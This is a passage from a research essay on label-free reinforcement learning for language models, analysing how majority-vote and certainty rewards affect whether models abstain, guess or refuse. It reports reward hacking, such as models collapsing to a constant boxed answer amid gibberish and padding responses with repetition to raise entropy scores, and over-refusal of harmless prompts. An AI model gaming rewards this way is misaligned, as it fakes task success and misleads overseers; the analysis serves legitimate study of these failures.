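A model can also get full agreement by ignoring the prompt. If it gives the same readable answer to every question, all rollouts match the majority and each earns the maximum reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a model is optimal under their reward. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would earn the same reward as one that always answered correctly, provided that the extractor parsed the phrase as an answer.

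After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded to every prompt with a boxed 1 surrounded by incoherent text. One complete response consisted of the word "drained", the boxed 1, and the words "Zac MemoryStream". When the agreement reward jumped, accuracy on other problems fell and the model's output moved sharply away from that of the original model, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding.

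Other models have collapsed in much the same way. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority vote and found that nearly all its answers were 1 by the last 50 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed Qwen2.5-3B reason coherently about different science problems and then give 0 as the boxed answer to each.

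Many different policies earn the maximum reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why training ends at a constant answer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters. When one answer wins on more prompts than any other, training raises a score for that answer that the model uses on all prompts, so the answer becomes more likely everywhere and wins more votes. They also argue that a penalty for moving away from the original model does little to prevent this. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a short final answer adds much less to it than changing a long chain of reasoning. This argument fits the coherent reasoning that Rahman and colleagues saw, but not the incoherent text from Shafayat and colleagues' model.

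Once a model has collapsed into answering "I don't know", the vote keeps it there. If all 16 rollouts are "I don't know", the model doesn't change. If 15 are "I don't know" and one is the correct answer, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each abstention gets +0.26. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes the general pattern: as the majority grows, the advantages of the rollouts in it shrink towards zero, while the penalty for each rollout outside it becomes very large. This penalty comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Shafayat and colleagues observed collapse with an algorithm that omits that division, so collapse doesn't depend on the penalty.

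Ye and colleagues' proof shows that a constant answer is stable once a model is close to it, but not that every run gets there, although they call the collapse inevitable. Their feedback argument also holds the scores of all other answers fixed. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model came to answer nearly every problem consistently, and its accuracy held up. They suspect that the model quickly reached agreement on so few problems and then had nothing left to learn, whereas a steady supply of new problems favours an answer that works for all of them. Training on DAPO also stayed stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. With these fixed labels, a constant answer no longer earns full reward. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when label-free training works as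 unsettled.

None of these collapses ended in "I don't know". The models were working on mathematics and science problems, on which they presumably almost never abstained, and Shafayat and colleagues' program ignored responses without a readable answer. A model seems more likely to end up always abstaining when it is trained on general questions, because "I don't know" fits any question, while 1 is a plausible answer to only a few. A developer who measured only how often that model abstained on unanswerable questions would see a perfect score. To detect the problem, they would also need to test the model on questions it used to answer correctly.

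### From safety refusals to admitted ignorance

These results fit the rule that a majority vote amplifies whichever behaviour starts ahead, if the lead is counted in votes after answer extraction rather than in responses. Training on other prompts can still override the lead on any one prompt. The claim that refusals rarely form a majority is therefore false for majority-vote training in general. It may still be true of "I don't know" answers, which differ from safety refusals in ways that affect the vote.

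Before training, Qwen-0.5B already gave a harmless response to 59% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and developers train instruction-tuned models specifically to refuse such requests. A model may abstain much less often when someone asks for an obscure date. Guesses at a year are also short and can easily coincide, whereas harmful responses are long and rarely end alike. An abstention would therefore need a larger share of the rollouts to win the vote than a safety refusal does.

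The model may also learn something different from a winning refusal than from a winning "I don't know". Harm is usually visible in the request, so a model can learn to refuse harmful requests and keep answering others. But the wording of a question often doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. A model may know when the railway reached Llanbrynmair but not when the first stationmaster retired, though the questions look similar. If abstention wins on the second question, training could easily make the model abstain on the first.

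*KnowRL* comes closer to admissions of ignorance, but its "infeasible" label mixes several kinds of refusal. Kale and Dhami's example for Qwen is a request for the best way to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A language model could probably write that code, so calling the task infeasible amounts to a safety refusal. Their example for Llama is a request for the exact cause of a mass extinction, with irrefutable evidence, which nobody can supply. Most of the SelfAware questions are of this second kind. When Yin and colleagues sorted 100 of the unanswerable ones, half were purely subjective or philosophical, and another quarter had no scientific consensus.

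The experiments with safety refusals are good evidence that a stock phrase can win a vote and that training then makes it more common, but they are weak evidence of how often "I don't know" would win on questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. Measuring that would require counting the votes on such questions, with all wordings of "I don't know" treated as one answer.

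## Certainty rewards and the entropy of an abstention

A certainty reward scores an answer from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing it, so no parser can discard an abstention before it is scored. Published formulas can rank the same abstention and the same guess in opposite orders, so whether the abstention scores badly, as the usual argument claims, depends partly on the formula.

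### Four measures of certainty

Let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of a response. At each position $t$, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_t(v)$, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The token it wrote has probability $p_t(y_t)$. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats.

RENT, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, rewards low token-level entropy, averaged over the response:

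$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The entropy $H(p_t)$ is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is largest when all tokens are equally likely.

The average log-probability considers only the tokens that the model wrote. He and colleagues list it under the name "trajectory-level entropy":

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

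The whole-sequence probability multiplies the same token probabilities together:

$$r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

He et al. attribute this reward to RLSC (Reinforcement Learning via Self Confidence). *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) proposed RLSC partly to avoid the computation required for TTRL's 64 votes per question.

Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues use in Intuitor, compares each distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the probability $1/|V|$:

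$$r_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log p_t(v)$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Token-level entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole distribution at each position, regardless of which token the model picks. All rollouts for a prompt have the same distribution at the first position, because only the prompt precedes it. A rollout that opens with an improbable "I" therefore gets the same first term as one that opens with a probable "The". Unlike average log-probability and whole-sequence probability, these two rewards don't directly penalise an abstention for an unlikely opening.

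Prabhudesai and colleagues note that entropy and self-certainty measure divergence from the uniform distribution in opposite directions. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In an invented vocabulary of four tokens, suppose one distribution gives 0.499 to each of two tokens and 0.001 to each of the others, while another gives 0.91 to one token and 0.03 to each of the rest. The even split has the higher entropy, 0.71 nats against 0.40, but also the higher self-certainty, 2.42 against 1.27. A model split evenly between two years could therefore receive a high self-certainty reward if it gives almost no probability to anything else.

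### Spread across rollouts and uncertainty within one

The usual argument confuses two kinds of entropy. One is the spread of answers across rollouts, which is 1.31 nats for the 16 answers in the stationmaster example. Semantic entropy measures this kind of spread, and it can help detect ignorance. But the spread is a single number for the whole group, so if it were the reward, every rollout would get the same reward and every advantage would be zero.

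The other kind of uncertainty is token by token within one response. It differs between rollouts, so a reward based on it can favour one rollout over another. The two kinds are related because, for responses sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the expected sum of the token entropies equals the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. But that total includes differences in wording as well as in answers, and the sum for a particular response can be far below the average. A model may guess a dozen different years across rollouts and still be nearly certain of each word of "I don't know" once it has begun the phrase. It may also reach the same answer every time through differently worded reasoning, which gives high token entropy but no variation in the answer.

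Some evidence suggests that the opening of a response largely settles whether a model abstains. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its most probable abstention-starting token with its most probable other token. The more probable of the two matched what the full response did in 97.6% of cases on average. On unanswerable questions, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma-3 4B. The models always picked the most probable token, so these figures don't show how often sampled rollouts would abstain. They also don't give the probabilities of the words after the opening.

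*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B refuses because it doesn't know the answer, it nearly always begins with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The rest of that phrase should be easy for the model to predict after the first word or two, although this is inferred from the wording, not from measured entropy.

### A short abstention and a long guess

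An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose one rollout abstains in four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, while another guesses in 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.15.

| | Abstention | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 4 | 50 |
| Total log-probability | −1.76 | −7.50 |
| Average log-probability | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.17 | 0.00055 |

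The average log-probability is higher for the guess, while the whole-sequence probability is higher for the abstention. In the same group of 16 rollouts, with four such abstentions and twelve such guesses, each abstention would get an advantage of −1.73 under the average log-probability and +1.73 under the whole-sequence probability.

Averaging also hides most of the model's ignorance about the fact. Suppose one token of the guess names the year, and the model gave that token a probability of 0.1. This lowers the guess's total log-probability by 2.30, but it lowers the average over 50 tokens by only 0.046. The unlikely opening of the abstention lowers its average by 0.40, because the abstention has only four tokens. The average mostly measures how predictable the sentence is, and a sentence can be very predictable even when the model has made up the year.

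Token-level entropy would probably give the same ranking as the average log-probability. The abstention and the guess have the same distribution at the first position, but if its entropy were 1.5 nats, it would add 0.375 to the abstention's average and only 0.03 to the guess's. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy near the end of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy, and entropy near the start hardly at all. A reward computed only on the last few tokens would leave out the uncertain opening of an abstention, and would give the year more weight if the guess ended with it.

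The abstention in the example could score higher than the guess without being any more honest. If it continued with tokens at a probability of 0.95, its average would rise above the guess's −0.15 at the sixteenth token. "I don't know" might therefore score lower than the guess while a longer stock phrase with the same meaning scores higher. The four-token version would also score higher than the guess if its opening had a probability above about 0.64. A model that already tends to abstain on a question could therefore be rewarded for abstaining, much as a common abstention can win a vote.

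In an appendix, He and colleagues argue that a group of certainty rewards, including the average log-probability, always score a more probable response higher. The example contradicts this, because the abstention is about 310 times as probable as the guess but has a lower average log-probability. The claim holds for the average log-probability when the responses are the same length, and for the whole-sequence probability at any length.

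Their formulas for the optimum of one round of training show how differently the two rewards can affect an abstention. With penalty strength $\beta = 0.1$ and the rewards held fixed, the odds of the abstention against this particular guess would fall to about a twentieth of their starting value under the average log-probability, but rise to about 5.5 times that value under the whole-sequence probability. A single training step would produce only part of either change.

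A certainty reward can also change which answer the model prefers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In two of the other three, the default answer changed from wrong to right, and the rollout with the highest reward had usually been correct during training. A rollout whose answer differs from the default can earn the highest certainty reward, and repeated rewards can make that answer the new default. A confidently worded abstention could become the default in the same way, although the experiment didn't test this.

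### The measured entropy of safety refusals

The clearest measurements are of safety refusals. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and measured the average token entropy of their responses.

| Model | Safe refusals (nats) | Harmful responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
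| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Refusals had lower entropy on average than harmful responses in every model, which contradicts the claim that refusals in general have high entropy. The two distributions overlap considerably, though. If both were normal with equal variance, the reported effect sizes would mean that a random refusal had lower entropy than a random harmful response about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B.

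These averages pool responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues' training experiment provides more direct evidence. They trained the models on 15,000 unlabelled prompts with negative token entropy as the reward, the same formula RENT uses. The share of jailbreak attacks that failed rose from 84.3% to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.7% to 98.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 95.6% to 100% for Llama-3.2-3B. A certainty reward can therefore strengthen refusals without labelled responses.

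Shen and colleagues suggest that refusals have low entropy because safety training repeats a few refusal patterns. Kim and Kim (2026) provide related evidence in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned base models on safety responses that contained a stock refusal, an explanation, or both. Llama-3.1-8B had lower entropy at the first token after training on both parts than after training on explanations alone, both on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look harmful. It also refused more harmless requests when trained with the stock refusal, complying with 39% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest-Safe set, compared with 71% when trained without it.

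Developers could probably lower the entropy of "I don't know" in the same way, by training a model to abstain in one fixed phrase. A certainty reward might then favour abstention, but the model might also start to abstain on questions it could answer. Neither study measured refusals due to ignorance, and a model trained on few "I don't know" answers may not word them consistently.

### Abstentions that follow reasoning

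A reasoning model may write several hundred tokens about what a question leaves out before it abstains. These tokens count towards the reward too, and their entropy may be high even if the final sentence is predictable.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models to judge whether a question gives enough information before trying to solve it. If the model judges that it doesn't, it must stop and abstain. The training used labels marking which questions were answerable. As a diagnostic example, Gu and colleagues measured token entropy on a geometry question that asked about the distances between three points without explaining how the points were chosen or how to measure the distances.

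| Training | Response | Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) | Tokens above 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 384 | 0.261 | 8.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Answer | 384 | 0.233 | 5.7% |
| Judge first, then solve | Abstention | 212 | 0.672 | 29.7% |

The two answers filled in the question's missing details as if it were a familiar contest problem. In the abstention, entropy was highest on the tokens that named those details. If these were three rollouts of one model, RENT would give the abstention the lowest reward, and the model would learn to avoid the careful response.

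The abstention might still be more probable as a whole sequence. Multiplying mean entropy by length gives about 142 nats for the abstention and 100 for the untrained model's answer, so the answer is more probable by this estimate. But both answers are exactly 384 tokens long, which suggests that the analysis cut them off there. At 0.261 nats per token, the untrained model's answer would reach 142 nats after about 550 tokens, and the untrained models averaged more than 2,600 tokens on questions of this kind. If the full answer was close to that length, the abstention was probably the likelier of the two.

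Gu and colleagues also measured entropy across two benchmarks of questions with missing information. The average was 0.359 nats for the untrained model, 0.389 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.625 after the judge-first training. These averages cover all the tokens a model generated, including those in answers, so they don't measure abstentions alone. They also compare models with different training, whereas a certainty reward compares rollouts from one model. The judge-first model had learned its format from 1,091 generated examples, and that fine-tuning may itself have raised the entropy. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once.

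Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also used missing-information questions, raised the abstention rate from 18.6% to 52.7% in one model and from 21.1% to 63.6% in the other, but the average entropy hardly changed. These abstentions may have had low entropy, and the explicit judging step may have caused most of the later rise in entropy. But the average gives every token equal weight, so long attempts at a solution could have outweighed many short abstentions. Averaging entropy separately for the same model's answers and abstentions would distinguish these explanations.

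The abstention on the geometry question had an entropy of 0.672 nats, within the range that Shen and colleagues measured for safety refusals. Those refusals were compared with harmful responses at 1.0 to 1.4 nats, while this abstention would have been compared with fluent mathematics at about 0.25. The figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but they illustrate why an abstention's entropy doesn't determine its reward by itself. The group-relative advantage also depends on how predictable the other responses are, and a confident guess in a familiar format can be very predictable.

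### How each reward fails, and what that implies for abstention

He et al. compared five label-free rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO mathematics problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and tracked accuracy, entropy and response length. They didn't count abstentions, so the effects on abstention are inferred from the reward formulas and from how the training failed.

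Performance declined gradually under both self-certainty and majority voting, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the data. Under majority voting, whether an abstention is rewarded still depends on its share of the votes. The self-certainty reward doesn't depend on how often the model abstains, so a rare abstention could become more likely if the model's next-token distributions were sharply peaked throughout it. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more probable response doesn't necessarily have higher self-certainty. The slow decline may leave more time to stop training before the model's behaviour changes much, but it doesn't show that the model would keep abstaining.

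Token-level entropy and average log-probability both led to repetitive text. Repeating a phrase adds highly predictable tokens, which improve the average. In the invented example, the model could follow its four-token abstention with 36 repeated tokens at a probability of 0.99. The average log-probability would rise from −0.44 to −0.05, above the guess's −0.15. Padding can raise a guess's reward in the same way, so the benefit goes to whichever response the model learns to repeat. Even if the model learned to repeat "I don't know", the higher reward would come from the repetition, and the model could earn it on questions it could answer.

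Using the whole-sequence probability as the reward led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number no greater than 1. This favors a brief abstention over a long derivation, even a correct one, but a bare guess can be just as short. If the model answers only "1887" with a probability of 0.3, that guess gets a higher reward than the abstention, which has a probability of 0.17. Varied wording also hurts abstentions here, as it can in a vote, because each phrasing has a lower probability and the formula doesn't add those probabilities together.

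He and colleagues suggest that normalising for length, for example with the average log-probability, would reduce the bias towards brevity. In the invented abstention example, the guess would then win instead. The change would also use the formula that led to repetition in their own comparison. A developer who changes the normalisation to get fuller mathematical solutions could therefore also change how the model handles questions it can't answer, and a mathematics benchmark wouldn't show this.

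These rewards can't directly reinforce an abstention that the model never samples. He and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt by default. If each rollout has a 20% chance of abstaining, about 17% of groups will contain no abstention, and if the chance is 2%, about 85% will contain none. In those groups the program compares guesses only with other guesses, and raising the probability of the most certain ones leaves less for everything else, including "I don't know". A base model such as Qwen3-1.7B-Base may rarely abstain because it hasn't had the instruction tuning that teaches stock refusals, so the low probability of starting an abstention could matter more than the entropy of the abstention itself.

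## What happens on unanswerable questions

No published study appears to have rewarded a model for agreeing with its own answers and then compared how often it abstained on unanswerable questions before and after. Kale and Dhami's *KnowRL* comes closest, but it rewarded agreement on the labels "feasible" and "infeasible", and its F1 scores don't show how often the trained model would abstain when simply asked a question. Studies of gold-label training have measured abstention directly, and their results are useful here to the extent that gold-label and agreement rewards score abstention the same way.

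### Refusal rates after gold-label training

Shi, Zhao and Song published the most detailed measurements in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (May 2025). They trained four models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. After each question, they instructed the model to reply with a boxed "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On an answerable problem, that reply received a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

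Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and 8% after. The models' average refusal rates before training were only between 0 and about 20%, so they had little room to fall.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The model o3-mini created these by altering DeepScaleR problems, for instance by deleting a needed fact or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the alterations correct, so about one in eight of the unanswerable problems may have been faulty.

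The table gives refusal rates after training on answerable problems only and after training on the 10% mixture. SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) is a human-checked test set of problems altered in the same way, and SelfAware contains factual questions.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
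| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

Both versions used the same models and the same algorithm, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself stop models from abstaining. The result depended on whether training ever rewarded abstention. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but reached about 0.9 when 30% were. It almost never abstained at first, so there were probably few abstentions to reinforce.

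Training on the mixture somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable problems. Most of the losses on four of the five test sets were between 0 and 5 points, but on problems from the 2023 AMC competition the models lost 8, 7, 3 and 10 points, in the order of the table. That set has only 40 problems. The largest loss was in the model that had hardly learned to refuse, so misplaced refusals can't explain all of the decline. Accuracy fell more clearly when half the training set was unanswerable, from an average of about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

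Only the exact boxed phrase counted as a refusal, so a model that explained in prose what was missing would count as having answered. The SelfAware test also used only the dataset's unanswerable questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 1.00. Shi and colleagues take the rise to 0.99 as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but ruling out blanket refusal would require testing the same models on factual questions they can answer.

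### Reasoning training and stated penalties

*AbstentionBench*, published in June 2025, tested a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, missing context and out-of-date information. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question. A small Llama model classified whether each response abstained, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains.

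In the best-known result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both models learned by imitating written-out reasoning rather than from a reward. The same study also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training, which isolates the effect of the reward better. Training as a whole raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, PPO with a gold-label reward, lowered recall. The benchmark's overall scores are for models such as GPT-4o and o1, which newer systems have since replaced, but the comparison between stages doesn't depend on having the latest model.

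Language models can answer nearly every question even when they are told that wrong answers lose points. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (November 2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told 11 frontier models that a correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of them and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by abstaining every time.

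These questions all have answers, so the result is about admitting ignorance rather than handling unanswerable questions, and it doesn't show what caused the behaviour. For better evidence about the cause, the same paper includes an experiment in which Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". When errors carried no penalty, the model abstained on almost no puzzles and got about 15% wrong. When errors were penalized more than abstentions, it learned to abstain on most of the hard ones.

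*Abstain-R1* (April 2026) found that training aimed at abstention helped models abstain, but that larger models and models tuned with reinforcement learning weren't consistently better at it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found fewer wrong answers when abstaining earned a moderate reward. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), raising the confidence threshold requested in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only 2 percentage points.

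### One deleted premise under two rewards

One of the altered problems from Shi and colleagues shows where a vote and a gold label part ways. In the original, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The integers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", three other solutions become possible:

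- 10 to 61, with 40 erased
- 18 to 52, with 21 erased
- 27 to 44, with 37 erased

The model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture replied "I don't know", reasoning that infinitely many combinations would fit. Only four combinations fit, so it was right to refuse but for the wrong reason, and it still received the full reward. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, grades more strictly and counts a refusal only if it addresses what is wrong with the question.

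Suppose a model answers the altered problem 16 times. Six rollouts give 7, perhaps because the model remembers the original, four give 37, two give 21, and four give a boxed "I don't know". If a label marks the problem as unanswerable, only the abstentions earn a reward, and each gets a group-relative advantage of +1.73. If the reward instead goes to the majority answer, 7, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.77, and the model learns to supply the missing premise from memory. A rollout that listed all four solutions would be more useful than any of these but would earn nothing under either reward.

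The gold-label reward does better here only because someone has marked the problem as unanswerable, and label-free training has no such mark. If the premise had gone missing by accident and the dataset still listed 7 as the answer, the gold-label reward would favor the same six rollouts as the vote.

On answerable problems the two rewards are much closer, since an abstention in the minority gets nothing from either. Experiments by Wilson and colleagues suggest that voting on such problems would reduce refusals about as much as gold labels did. In all five models they tested, the expected update from the vote pointed in the same direction as the expected update from gold labels, within measurement error, so if gold-label updates on these problems make a model refuse less, updates from the vote should too. Wilson and colleagues also used DeepScaleR, and two of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,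 were among those that lost nearly all their refusals in the PPO experiment. However, their prompt didn't invite the model to say "I don't know", so their rollouts probably contained few abstentions.

The effect of training that includes unanswerable questions is harder to predict. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP questions, always in the wording the prompt specified, so its refusals would count as the same answer in a vote. If it refused a particular question in 30% of rollouts, the refusal would win unless more than 43% of the other rollouts shared an answer. Voting on such questions might therefore increase refusals. But 30% is an average over questions, and the model may have refused some nearly always and others never. In that case voting would mostly reinforce what the model already did on each question.

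### Whether the errors average out

Wilson and colleagues' explanation of why voting works suggests an objection. If wrong pseudo-labels on different problems largely cancel within a batch, perhaps the unfair penalties on abstention cancel as well. Their analysis gives a condition for this. They split the vote's update into a part along the gold-label update and a part that points elsewhere. The size of the second part, relative to the whole gold-label update, is $R_\perp$:

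$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong pseudo-label. The typical sizes of one prompt's error and gold-label update are $s_e$ and $s_g$, respectively. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the gold-label updates, respectively, point the same way on different prompts.

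Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, where this $\rho_g$ is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems where the majority was right. With 256 prompts, $R_\perp$ is 0.22 if the errors are unaligned and 0.35 if they are as aligned as the gold-label updates. As the batch grows, the unaligned value shrinks towards zero, but the aligned value never falls below 0.30 because a larger batch can't remove an error that all the prompts share.

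Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted gold labels and found that the effect on the expected update depended on which rewards were reversed. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the update pointing in the gold-label direction. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between the resulting expected update and the gold-label one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by the rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the gold-label direction.

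When "I don't know" loses a vote, the error has one part tied to the winning guess, which differs from prompt to prompt, and another part against abstention, which is shared across prompts. Suppose the prompt-specific part has length 1 and a random direction, while the shared part has length 0.2 and a fixed direction. Over 100 such prompts, the specific parts partly cancel and add up to a length of about 10, while the shared parts add up to 20, so the penalty on abstention would dominate even though it is weaker on each prompt.

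This assumes that lowering the probability of "I don't know" changes the parameters in a similar way on different prompts, which nobody appears to have measured. The changes may be only partly aligned, because the phrase follows different text each time. Some indirect support comes from Wilson and colleagues, who tested rewards that favour one kind of response on every prompt, such as longer or more confident responses. Each of these rewards had errors at least ten times as aligned as those of a random reward.

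The penalty also doesn't have to fall on every prompt, since abstentions could win some votes. In the blackboard example, the four losing abstentions have a combined advantage of −3.1. Six abstentions that won a vote of 16 would have a combined advantage of +7.7, enough to offset two and a half such losses. If abstentions won about two in seven votes of this kind, the direct pushes toward and against them would roughly balance. This requires the program to count abstentions as votes. In Wilson and colleagues' setup, a response without a boxed answer has no vote and always earns 0, so an abstention in plain prose could never win, however common it was.

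Even if averaging over a batch perfectly cancelled the effects of wrong pseudo-labels, it wouldn't protect abstention. The vote would then work like gold-label training, and gold-label training on answerable problems cut refusals to almost nothing in three of Shi and colleagues' four models.

Wilson and colleagues also had to exclude from their main analysis any prompt on which all rollouts earned the same gold-label reward, because such a prompt contributes nothing to the gold-label update. An unanswerable question would be excluded if no rollout could match its label. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 prompts. When they put these prompts back, the vote's update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the size of the gold-label update, and $R_\perp$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75, but the expected direction didn't change detectably. The vote updated the model on prompts where gold labels would not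 have changed it, but in mathematics those updates had no clear common direction. The result might differ if many of the rollouts had been abstentions.

### Effects on questions outside the training set

Training can change how a model answers questions it wasn't trained on. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six mathematics problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. They chose problems on which the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong. In every case, the model's default answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar effect with a voting reward. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the majority was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps on other problems.

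This offers only limited reassurance that training on wrong answers can do good elsewhere. He and colleagues had already studied both test problems, and the most confident rollouts for both were usually correct, so training on almost anything that made the model follow its most confident reasoning would have helped. The blackboard problem without its premise has no correct number for the model to move towards. The same effect would strengthen whichever response the model was already most confident in, and that might be 7.

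Abstention also spreads between subjects. Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, yet the 10% mixture raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on factual questions from 0.01 to 0.94. If penalties for abstaining spread as easily as rewards for it, label-free training on mathematics could reduce abstention on questions about history or medicine, even if the training set contained no unanswerable questions.

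### Ill-posed questions in self-play

Some systems generate unanswerable questions by accident. In self-play, one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them, so people don't have to write either the questions or the answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes one such system, and R-Zero (2025) is another. Both use the majority vote to decide which answers to reward.

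R-Zero rewards its question-writer most when half of the solver's rollouts agree on an answer, on the assumption that such questions are neither too easy nor too hard. A question with a missing condition can also divide the rollouts this way, and is easier to write. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The count did not include a human check of these verdicts, but the fall is far larger than the sampling error.

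R-Zero's filter makes the problem worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, and in the fifth round only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. By these figures, a valid question was about 59% as likely to pass as an invalid one. The filter also works against abstention. If the solver rejected a bad question in 15 of 16 rollouts, agreement would be 94%, so the filter would discard the question and the solver would earn nothing for rejecting it.

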